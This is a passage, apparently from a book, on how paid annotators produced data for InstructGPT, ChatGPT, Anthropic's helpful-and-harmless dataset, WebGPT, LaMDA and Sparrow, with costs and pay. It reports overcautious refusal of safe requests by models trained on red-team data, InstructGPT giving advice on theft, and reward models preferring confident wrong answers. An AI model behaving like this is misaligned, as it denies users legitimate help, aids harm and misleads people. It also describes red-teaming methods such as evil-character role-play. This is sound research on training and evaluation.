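Only one annotator judged most comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to cost. Earlier experiments on summaries had suggested that this was a sensible way to spend a fixed budget, but customers' requests sometimes touched on politics or religion, which summaries of Reddit posts rarely do. With one verdict per item, the researchers couldn't tell which requests divided people, or whether a disagreement reflected carelessness or a difference in values. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority, the views of annotators from that group might deserve extra weight, but their data didn't allow them to apply such a weighting.

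OpenAI's researchers tested whether the reward model had picked up the quirks of particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the choices of the unfamiliar group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators it had learned from. The small drop suggests that most of what it learned was common to the whole team. But the annotators had all come through the same suppliers and the same screening test, so they may share opinions that other people don't.

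Early in the project, annotators also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because annotators couldn't see what customers were doing with the answers and had to guess too much about how the text would be used. An insulting paragraph would be harmful coming from a customer service assistant but useful to someone building a filter for insults. The researchers replaced the label with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Most of these faults were too rare in answers to customers' requests to show a difference between models.

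The instructions also required annotators to rank helpfulness above truth and harmlessness when they produced training data, because teaching a model when to refuse involved design decisions that the researchers left for later. In the final evaluation, annotators put truth and harmlessness first. The effect of the training priority was plain in the model's answers. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 only produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice, including bribing an employee.

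A language classifier classified about 96% of the dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or more. The rest included Esperanto and Tibetan but not Tagalog or Bengali, the main languages of the Philippines and Bangladesh, although more than 40% of the annotators who gave a nationality came from those countries. The annotators could therefore probably have produced data in languages that the researchers never asked for. They were generally supposed to skip requests they lacked the expertise to judge, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple ones.

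Ouyang and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people supervise every task, so they hoped the model would apply what it had learned to other tasks. InstructGPT partly did so, writing a story in French when asked but answering a similar request in Swedish mostly in English.

The training set also had few requests based on a false assumption. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers had instructed annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the model learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers thought they could largely fix both faults by having annotators deliberately look for the model's weaknesses,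 but they hadn't collected that kind of data.

### Results against GPT-3 and against recycled data

Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful one, but showed no clear improvement on tests of bias.

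Most of the people who judged these answers had also written training data, which could have biased the result, but the separate group of annotators, who had written none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Many test prompts also came from customers writing for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

GPT-3 also improved with very little labour. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make it behave more like an assistant, and the team put the best version in front of every request. InstructGPT's share of preferences over GPT-3 then fell from 85% to 71%.

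FLAN and T0, two collections from 2021, were another cheap alternative. They reuse existing academic datasets by attaching written instructions to them. A set of film reviews marked positive or negative, for example, becomes a set of requests to classify a review. Instructions written once for a dataset apply to all of its thousands of examples, so each example costs very little. FLAN has 1.2 million examples and T0 has 96 million. Ouyang and colleagues trained copies of the full-sized GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

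Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. A comparison with GPT-3 trained only on the 12,725 demonstrations is more informative, because it leaves out the effect of the rankings. Annotators preferred the FLAN model's answers to this GPT-3 model's about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27% of the time. Roughly 13,000 examples made for the purpose therefore worked better than about seventy times as many recycled ones. More FLAN data probably wouldn't have changed this, since the FLAN model's scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

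Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between academic tasks and what customers wanted. Researchers tend to build datasets for tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and questions with a known answer, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming, which a person has to judge, made up about 57%. The test used OpenAI's own customers, so it favoured data made with them in mind, and the recycled data might well have done better on a set of academic tasks. But a company selling a general assistant cared about its customers' requests, and it had to pay people to produce data suited to them.

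InstructGPT, which learned from both demonstrations and rankings, beat the model trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much the model would have improved if annotators had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations instead, a comparison Wu and colleagues had made for summaries.

### How cheap was it?

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the cost of making a model follow instructions is modest compared with pretraining. They measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. Training the full-sized model on demonstrations took 4.9 of these units and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

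That percentage excludes the cost of the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data also cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but they give no amount. At $15 an hour, wages for the 20,000 hours would come to roughly $300,000. If pretraining had cost $10 million, to pick a round number, computing for the later stages would have cost about $180,000 at the same prices. Wages would then have been the larger expense, but the two together would have been less than 5% of the cost of pretraining. Wages would have exceeded the later computing costs as long as pretraining cost less than about $17 million.

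So the claim probably holds even if the true hourly rate was several times higher. At $50 an hour, the median advertised for AI training work in December 2026, the same hours would cost $1 million. The estimate excludes the suppliers' fees, the cost of testing applicants who failed and the researchers' own time, which was considerable because they had so much contact with the contractors.

The annotators produced about 14,400 demonstrations and 51,100 rankings, including those set aside for checking. If all 20,000 hours had gone into these, each would have taken an average of 18 minutes and cost about $4.60 at $15 an hour. The true averages were probably lower, since some of the time presumably went into training and into evaluating the finished models.

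The project was cheap partly because it limited how much annotation it bought. Using three annotators per ranking would have tripled most of the bill, and covering twenty languages properly would have required new teams. Customers had also written most of the prompts for free. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers were an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The model learned to serve these customers' particular needs.

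### ChatGPT's trainers

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in a short announcement instead of a full paper. ChatGPT had to hold a conversation, and examples with one instruction and one answer don't show a model how to respond to follow-up questions. Annotators, whom the company called AI trainers, therefore wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues.

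Having one person play both user and assistant is cheaper than pairing two people, and editing a suggestion is usually quicker than writing a reply from scratch. But a person who makes up the question already knows what answer is coming, so they are unlikely to misunderstand it or lose patience. The suggestions may also have drawn the trainers towards the model's existing style. OpenAI didn't state in the announcement how often the trainers accepted them.

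For the rankings, trainers talked to the chatbot itself. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model generate several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then used the results for reinforcement learning and repeated the process several times. OpenAI could reuse a single conversation because it contained many messages that could become ranking tasks.

The announcement also traces some of ChatGPT's faults to the trainers' work. ChatGPT was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Demonstrations could also teach it to make things up. If a trainer who knows the population of Dhaka writes it in an answer, a model that doesn't know the figure learns to state one anyway. The best answer depends on what the model knows, which the trainer can't see. Rankings didn't fully solve the problem, because nothing in the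 reinforcement learning stage checked answers against the facts.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of trainers, their hours, their pay or the amount of data they produced. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company also used workers in Kenya, who earned less than $2 an hour, to help remove toxic material from ChatGPT.

The basic task has changed little since then. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise a set of possible replies. InstructGPT's annotators also had to work out what a stranger meant before judging the answers. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million users, so OpenAI no longer has to pay for ordinary requests, but many of them probably don't realise that a person may read what they type. A model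 now removes personal details before the contractors see a conversation, though OpenAI admits that the model misses some.

The workforce has grown from about 40 people to thousands, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

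## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data: conversations with crowdworkers

OpenAI tested its InstructGPT annotators carefully before hiring them. At about the same time, Anthropic collected similar data from crowdworkers it hardly tested, who chatted with a model and chose between its replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the project. Anthropic released the data, which researchers call the HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 papers citing the project and more than 200 models trained on the dataset.

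### One session

A worker types a request into a chat window. In one example from Anthropic's instructions, someone with a cat has just got a dog and wants the two to get along. The model writes two replies. One might advise introducing the animals slowly and giving each a place to retreat to, while the other might say they sound cute and ask for a description. The worker marks on a scale which reply is more helpful and by how much. The better reply is added to the conversation, the worker writes a follow-up, and the model writes two new replies.

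Each model turn produced one comparison, and a typical conversation had about four. Because the workers wrote the requests themselves, they knew what would count as a good answer and didn't first need to study a post or a stranger's request. But all the comparisons in a conversation concerned the same topic, which limits what a reward model can learn from them.

For red-teaming, workers used almost the same interface. They tried to get the model to help with something harmful, such as robbing a bank, or to use toxic language, and picked the *more harmful* reply each time.

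Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because the researchers wanted to test a training method rather than define good behaviour. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

The researchers put a set of sample conversations in front of other text, recorded the model's probabilities for each next token, and then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the samples. They did this in place of supervised fine-tuning, so nobody wrote demonstrations for training. This gave them a passable assistant for workers to talk to, which they then improved with reinforcement learning. Sites including StackExchange and Reddit, whose users write without pay, supplied comparisons for the first stage of training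 the reward models, which also saved labour.

Anthropic had not yet released a chatbot, so it had no customer requests to use for reinforcement learning. It used 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and generated another 369,000 by showing a language model about ten good human-written prompts at a time and having it write more. The model's prompts worked about as well as the workers'.

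### Who did the chatting

Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers invited people in the United States with a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gave to workers with a strong record. They also tried the marketplace's general and international workers, whose conversations seemed worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read some of the conversations, kept the people whose writing was varied and sophisticated, and banned a few others for very poor work. They didn't select people for agreeing with the researchers' own choices. They thought people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and writing was easier to check than judgment.

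The team later settled at around 30 "select" workers, about half of them freelancers from Upwork. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 71% had a university degree. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers worked less regularly and mainly did red-teaming.

Anthropic paid Upwork freelancers by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers by the task. It aimed to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, which was $15 an hour in 2022. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations from hourly workers, but those paid by the task were much faster. Although the two halves of the select team were similar in size, the Mechanical Turk half produced 80% to 85% of the team's comparisons in a typical week, four to six times as many per person. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more work, and their pay rewarded short conversations.

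Because workers were paid per task, a slower model also reduced their earnings. When Anthropic switched to a system that wrote 16 replies and showed only the best, workers complained in the project's chat room that each conversation took longer, and the researchers raised the rate. They also often paid bonuses to workers who lost time to technical faults. This workforce no longer exists in the same form, since Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

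### Retraining every week

The researchers collected the data in three stages, with a better model in the chat window each time.

| Stage | What the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The model trained on sample conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, showing only its best replies, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
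| Online | Models trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

At four comparisons each, the 162,000 comparisons represent about 40,000 conversations.

The online stage lasted about five weeks. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the newest comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and chatbots from scratch, and gave the new chatbots to the workers. The new comparisons kept the reward models up to date as the chatbots' answers improved. Weekly rounds also let the workers go at their own pace, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had needed labels during training.

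The schedule required about 4,400 comparisons a week. If the select team did them all, each person judged an average of nearly 150 pairs a week. The work also became harder, because both replies were now usually decent. The final reward model's accuracy is a rough measure of this. It predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data.

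Workers also had to keep finding new things to ask. The researchers discouraged repetition and suggested tasks such as pasting in a long article and asking questions about it, or having the model rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper. During this stage they also let Upwork freelancers edit a reply, and recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits made up less than 10% of the online data.

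Newer comparisons were more useful than older ones. Bai and colleagues trained one chatbot on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages, and workers clearly preferred the second. Better models may not explain all of the gain, because the workers' judgement had probably improved over the project too. In practice, a company that retrains every week benefits from both.

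### The price of light supervision

Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues reported 77% for their closely supervised summary annotators. By the earlier information formula for summaries, a worker's verdict carries about 0.05 bits about the researchers' view at 63% agreement and 0.22 bits at 77%. Anthropic would have needed about four and a half times as many comparisons to learn as much about what its researchers wanted as it would have at 77% agreement. Agreement with researchers is a harsh standard, because the worker had written the request and may have known better than a researcher which reply was useful. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually difficult.

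Much of the disagreement seems to have been random error, which a reward model can average out. The largest reward model, trained only on workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

The researchers tried to measure quality more formally by having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because their replies were harder to judge. Workers' skill as reviewers also didn't predict whose conversations the researchers admired. This casts some doubt on the theory that good writers make good judges, though the scores may have been too noisy to show a link.

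Averaging couldn't correct mistakes that workers had in common. They often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have checked in seconds. Workers had detailed instructions to check specific claims and treat all links with suspicion, but Bai and colleagues say they didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers paid by the task had a reason to skip it. The reward model learned to give confident detail high scores. In one test written by the researchers, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The reward model scored a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than an answer that admitted not knowing.

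There is less evidence that the workers rewarded flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 18,060 of the dataset's comparisons. The preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did in 35.5% of comparisons, equally in 39.6% and less in 24.9%. The lean towards agreement was about 15 percentage points when the user made a correct factual claim, but only 3 when the user made an invalid moral claim.

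Plainly bad data was also fairly rare. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of the dataset that leaves out about 3,600 of some 76,000 training pairs, mostly because neither reply was clearly better.

### Against professional writers

The chatbot was trained without demonstrations, so it had never learned from skilled people's examples of good answers. To compare it with skilled writers, the researchers hired people with good reviews on Upwork to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The chatbot answered each of the same requests 17 times, and the researchers used the answer their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot's answer to the writer's about 57% of the time (56% in the paper's more detailed account). For a version trained only to be helpful, the figure was 51%.

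Bai and colleagues urge caution about this result. Many of the writers' requests were "softball questions", common and open-ended, and few looked like things a person would really need help with. The researchers thought they could easily have written questions on which people would win.

The judges are also a problem, because they came from the same pool of crowdworkers whose preferences had trained the chatbot, and they rarely checked facts. For example, the chatbot's answer about the origin of the word "gaol" contained small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book. The result still suggests that paying these writers for thousands of demonstrations would have done little to please the judges, but we can't tell from it whether the writers' answers would have made the model more accurate.

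### Choosing the worse reply

Asking red-teamers to pick the more harmful reply let them draw the most harmful behaviour they could from the model. This instruction was also easier to understand than the one some workers had in early trials, which was to provoke harm but choose the *least* harmful reply. Those workers got confused and made mistakes.

The drawback became clear in training. Suppose a worker asks how to rob a bank, and one reply refuses while the other suggests a disguise. The worker picks the disguise, the conversation continues from there, and the next two replies are likely to be bad as well. The reward model is therefore trained on many degrees of bad behaviour but hardly any thoughtful responses later in the conversation, such as explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call this missing skill "hostage negotiation".

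A flat refusal was therefore enough to earn a high harmlessness score, and refusing is much easier to learn than being helpful. Some early versions of the chatbot told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they recommended that other teams ask workers to choose the better reply. Anthropic's later method, constitutional AI, used a model's judgements of harm instead of people's.

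Chehbouni and colleagues examined the replies that models had been trained to prefer using the red-team data. Workers marked the worse reply, so the other counts as the "harmless" choice, however bad it is. Of 4,200 such choices, only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question, and 43.7% were harmful. Workers also had no definition of harm, so their questions ranged from violent crime to what they might spell in alphabet soup, and each case had the same weight in the data.

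They then trained three small, older models on the dataset. One of them, a version of GPT-2, refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness data alone. With the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team conversations, so a model could learn to associate the words with unsafe requests. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, refusals of safe requests fell to 23%. They counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", which also catches confused replies, and larger models may be better at telling safe from unsafe requests. Still, the workers' instructions made refusals of safe requests likely, and more workers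 following the same instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

### Red-teaming as a job

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's red-team work more fully in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attacks on models of various sizes. All but 17 of these people came from Mechanical Turk. Workers wrote a short plan before each attack, then chatted with the model for about four turns, keeping to one topic and avoiding obvious profanity. Afterwards, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Showing two replies per turn doubled the chance of catching a bad one.

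Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task, and each task consisted of five conversations. The researchers found that people could finish at least two tasks an hour, so they estimated that the pay met or exceeded California's minimum wage. At two tasks an hour and four turns per conversation, a worker had 90 seconds to write each message, read two replies and choose between them. Anyone slower on a $7.50 task earned less than $15 an hour. Upwork freelancers got at least $20 an hour.

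The full set of attacks fills about 7,800 tasks, which would cost $58,000 to $74,000 at the Mechanical Turk rates. This is consistent with Ganguli and colleagues' figure of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers. *Human or Synthetic?* apparently uses the same figure as a price for human preference data. Ganguli and colleagues add that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so the workers received no more than about a tenth of what the dataset cost.

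About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 hostile conversations each. On Mechanical Turk, that many would have paid around $1,000 for up to 62 hours' work. Some workers raised their earnings by using a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for some group. These attacks counted towards their pay but added little to the data.

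Even deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult. The researchers had three other people review each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale, including the attacker's own rating, and rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

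Some attacks were beyond the workers' knowledge. A person without training in chemistry can't tell whether a model's instructions for making methamphetamine would work. Nobody in the dataset tried to make a model write malicious code. Anthropic's staff also succeeded in attacking the model by asking it to play an evil character, a trick the workers had missed. Covering these gaps would have required hiring experts, which the researchers left for later.

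### Protecting the people who provoke it

Ganguli and colleagues worried that the job might harm people, so they asked professionals who manage content moderators for advice. The instructions warned workers about what they might see, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged them to take breaks and switch to less upsetting tasks. Reviewers had to read attacks that other people had devised, but they could preview a conversation and skip it. Anthropic limited this reviewing to Upwork freelancers, who shared a chat room with the researchers.

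The professionals also recommended paying workers for their time, because quotas add stress. Anthropic did this for reviewers, but still paid Mechanical Turk workers, who made up 95% of the red team, by the task.

In a survey, reviewers rated their feelings from 0 to 4 after a batch of tasks. Ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive", and some reviewers called the work fun. But the 49 responses came from 15 people, who were paid hourly and were in daily contact with the researchers. The survey covered only reviewing, so it can't show how someone felt after 620 attempts to make a chatbot produce abuse.

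Other workplaces seem more harmful to workers. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, reports that red-teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than red-teaming ordinary software. Some red-teamers felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress. One said that managers had gradually moved pornography work from men to women, on the grounds that it could damage the men's health.

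*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with people in other jobs that involve similar interactions. It recommends more secure employment and "de-roling", a routine for leaving behind the character one has been playing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that psychological research on red-teamers is still limited, so it is uncertain how well such measures work.

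## WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow: paying people to check facts and rules

Anthropic's crowdworkers rarely checked facts or links, but three other projects of the period paid people to check more carefully. OpenAI's WebGPT quoted web pages so that annotators could see whether they supported its answers. Google trained LaMDA on the work of people who looked up its claims and rewrote them. DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 written rules, and workers tried to make it break them one at a time. Checking takes longer than stating a preference, and each project limited the extra work in a different way.

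### Ten minutes for a comparison

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and copy passages to use as references. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer from those passages. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

GPT-3 hadn't been trained on the browser's commands, so annotators first answered questions themselves in a version with buttons. They produced 6,209 of these demonstrations, at about 15 minutes each, and compared 21,548 pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes each. That works out to around 1,550 hours for the demonstrations and 3,590 for the comparisons. OpenAI paid by the hour but didn't publish the rate. At an illustrative $20 an hour, wages would have come to about $103,000.

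A WebGPT comparison took more than five times as long as one in the book-summary project, where annotators needed 1.8 minutes per comparison when they made three per reading. It was still a third quicker than a WebGPT demonstration, because the model had already found the sources. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the full set would have taken another 3,590 hours.

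Ten freelancers from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 people from the vendor Surge AI supplied the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Applicants did a few hours of paid trial work, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers and annotators also completed the same set of about 100 comparisons. Annotators agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, similar to the rates for the InstructGPT team. Five people produced about half the data. If they also worked half the hours, each spent more than 500 hours on the project, and these five largely determined which sources the model learned to treat as convincing.

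### Supported or true

Nakano and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They didn't ask annotators to find out whether an answer was true, because they thought independent research would be "difficult and subjective". Judging support requires less expertise and is easier to write clear instructions for, so annotators should agree more often.

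In a full comparison, the annotator read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked each claim for support and relevance. The annotator then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several points, such as coherence, and chose the more useful one overall. For most of the project, OpenAI required all these steps in only 10% of comparisons and just the final choice in the rest, so a full comparison presumably took longer than the ten-minute average.

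Judging support alone has a serious weakness, because a model can earn a high score by quoting whatever looks convincing and leaving out opposing evidence, which the annotator never sees. Nakano and colleagues found early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". It still answered more truthfully than GPT-3 overall on a test built around common misconceptions, and annotators preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

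A program can do part of the checking. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which marks its quotations so software can confirm they match the source word for word. A person then only has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer. WebGPT's browser ran a similar automatic check.

With Sparrow, DeepMind extended GopherCite's method to conversations, as Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow supported each sourced answer with a single fragment of a web page, usually no more than 500 characters long, so annotators had little to read. They judged 78% of its sourced answers plausible and supported, compared with 61% for a version that always searched but hadn't been trained on human feedback.

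Some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations against outside sources, and rated around 80% of its answers true or mostly true. The two figures come from different conversations, so their closeness doesn't show that support is a good measure of truth. An answer can also be faithful to a source that is wrong.

### A separate label for each fault

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) collected separate data on quality, safety and groundedness. A reply is grounded if known sources support what it says about the world.

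| Dataset | Dialogues | Turns | Annotators per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 | 121,000 or 61,000 | 5 |
| Safety | 8,000 | 48,000 | 3 |
| Groundedness: searches and rewritten replies | 4,000 | 40,000 | 3 to agree that a claim is common knowledge; number of rewriters not given |
| Groundedness: searches and rewrites marked right or wrong | 1,000 | 9,000 | Not given |

The paper gives two figures for the quality data. The larger one probably counts both sides of each conversation, and the smaller one only LaMDA's replies.

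To rate quality, workers judged whether a reply was sensible, then specific, then interesting, stopping at the first answer other than "yes". If someone says "I love Eurovision" and the chatbot replies "Me too", the reply is sensible but not specific, so workers skipped the question of whether it was interesting. A reply passed each test if at least three of the five workers said yes.

To collect safety data, workers chatted normally with LaMDA, raised sensitive topics, or tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three other workers then checked each reply against a list of harms. Of 48,348 labelled replies, 86% were safe. Google therefore paid for about 145,000 readings to find some 6,500 unsafe replies, or about 22 readings per unsafe reply.

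The groundedness data took the most work per reply. A worker first decided whether the reply contained a claim that needed checking. If three workers all knew the claim to be true, it counted as common knowledge. Otherwise, a worker typed search queries, read the results and rewrote the reply, adding links where the information came from the open web. LaMDA then learned to imitate the searches and the rewriting. In one test, it first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, although Miró was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After searching, it replaced the claim with a sourced remark about her Japanese flower arranging. With this training, 73.2% of LaMDA's replies containing claims about the world had support in known sources.

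Thoppilan and colleagues describe collecting such data as "expensive, time consuming, and complex", but they give no hours or wages. They say the complexity limited their efforts to compare workers' ratings with those of experts and to refine the instructions. They also didn't study patterns of disagreement, although they had three or five labels for many replies. The workers had little training and weak financial incentives. When Google asked workers to write replies for comparison, other workers found LaMDA's more interesting, though the researchers warned that this might be a low bar.

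All the workers on the safety data were in the United States. The people who held the conversations included Google employees, some of them volunteers, as well as crowdworkers. In an optional survey, 91% of this group had a degree and 56% were aged 25 to 34. A vendor supplied the 116 people who labelled the replies, and 77% of them had a degree.

### One rule at a time

Sparrow's rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening," were short enough for a worker to understand quickly. In a task called adversarial probing, a worker saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. Workers held 14,576 of these conversations. These and some ordinary conversations yielded about 27,500 ratings. Rating every probing conversation on all 23 rules would have taken about 335,000 ratings.

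Suppose a chatbot tells a user to move their savings into bonds. If two annotators are asked whether this is harmful, one might think of insults and say no, while the other thinks of the user's money and says yes. If they are asked whether the chatbot gave financial advice, both will probably say yes. The labels are then less noisy, so a classifier should need fewer of them.

Glaese and colleagues tested this on 1,078 conversations, which workers rated on the specific rules and on one general rule against harm. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a reply broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 for the general rule. Specific rules also made workers look for faults they would otherwise have overlooked. Workers testing the general rule rarely tried to get financial advice, although their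 instructions listed it as a harm. The general rule was also useful, because workers testing it found harms that none of the specific rules covered in at least 19 of 566 conversations.

The researchers then trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation had broken any rule. One took each rule as input along with the conversation, and the other produced a single safety rating. They evaluated both by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen conversation that broke a rule than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

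| Training conversations | Classifier that reads each rule | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-reading classifier beat the general one with half as many conversations, but it didn't necessarily need fewer human judgements. Both classifiers learned from the same rule-by-rule ratings, which the researchers merged into a single label for the general classifier. Two people rated each conversation on every rule, and nobody rated more than five rules per conversation. If that covered all 23 rules, each conversation needed 46 ratings and at least ten readings. Researchers who wanted only a general label could have asked one question about each conversation and used the time saved to collect ratings for more conversations. The classifiers also differed in design, so some of the advantage may have come from reading the rule's wording.

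After training on preferences and rules together, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations. Training didn't help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had collected less data on these rules to protect workers. That can't explain all of these failures, since medical and legal advice each had more than 1,000 ratings, while sexual aggression, which had only 284, isn't among the failures. They also point out that Sparrow could often find web pages that seemed to justify medical answers. Many of the people who chose between answers had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded answers that broke them.

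DeepMind recruited native English speakers in the UK who had at least an undergraduate degree. They completed five to ten practice tasks with explained answers, and for most tasks the researchers used data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. These workers still picked the same answer out of three only 67% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Company policy required researchers to pay at least the living wage for the worker's location, and an ethics committee reviewed the rates, but the paper doesn't include them. Workers could skip upsetting tasks without penalty.

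Collecting conversations designed to break rules was expensive, so the researchers also had a language model write provocative questions for reinforcement learning. They also saved money on comparisons by reusing 23,412 from GopherCite alongside the nearly 50,000 they had collected for Sparrow.

### One question under three designs

Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty. The chatbot replies that rivers carry dissolved minerals into the sea, that evaporation leaves them behind, and that seawater is about 3.5% salt. Assume every competing answer also makes three claims and each WebGPT answer has two references.

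| Design | Answers shown | Judgements | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, all steps | 2 | At least 22 | 1 |
| WebGPT, only the compulsory step | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LaMDA | 1 | Up to 30, plus any search and rewrite | Up to 11, plus any rewriter |
| Sparrow | 4 | 10, plus 1 for each rule checked | 1, plus 1 for each rule checked |

For WebGPT, the annotator decides whether the question makes sense, rates four references, and judges six claims for both support and relevance. The annotator then makes at least four partial comparisons and a final choice. For LaMDA, five workers answer three quality questions each. Three more judge harm, bias and misinformation, and another three decide whether the reply makes a claim and whether they know it to be true. Google collected these three kinds of data from separate conversations, so no single reply received all of these ratings. For Sparrow, the annotator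 says whether the chatbot should search, answers two questions about each reply, and picks the best. The rule ratings come from separate conversations.

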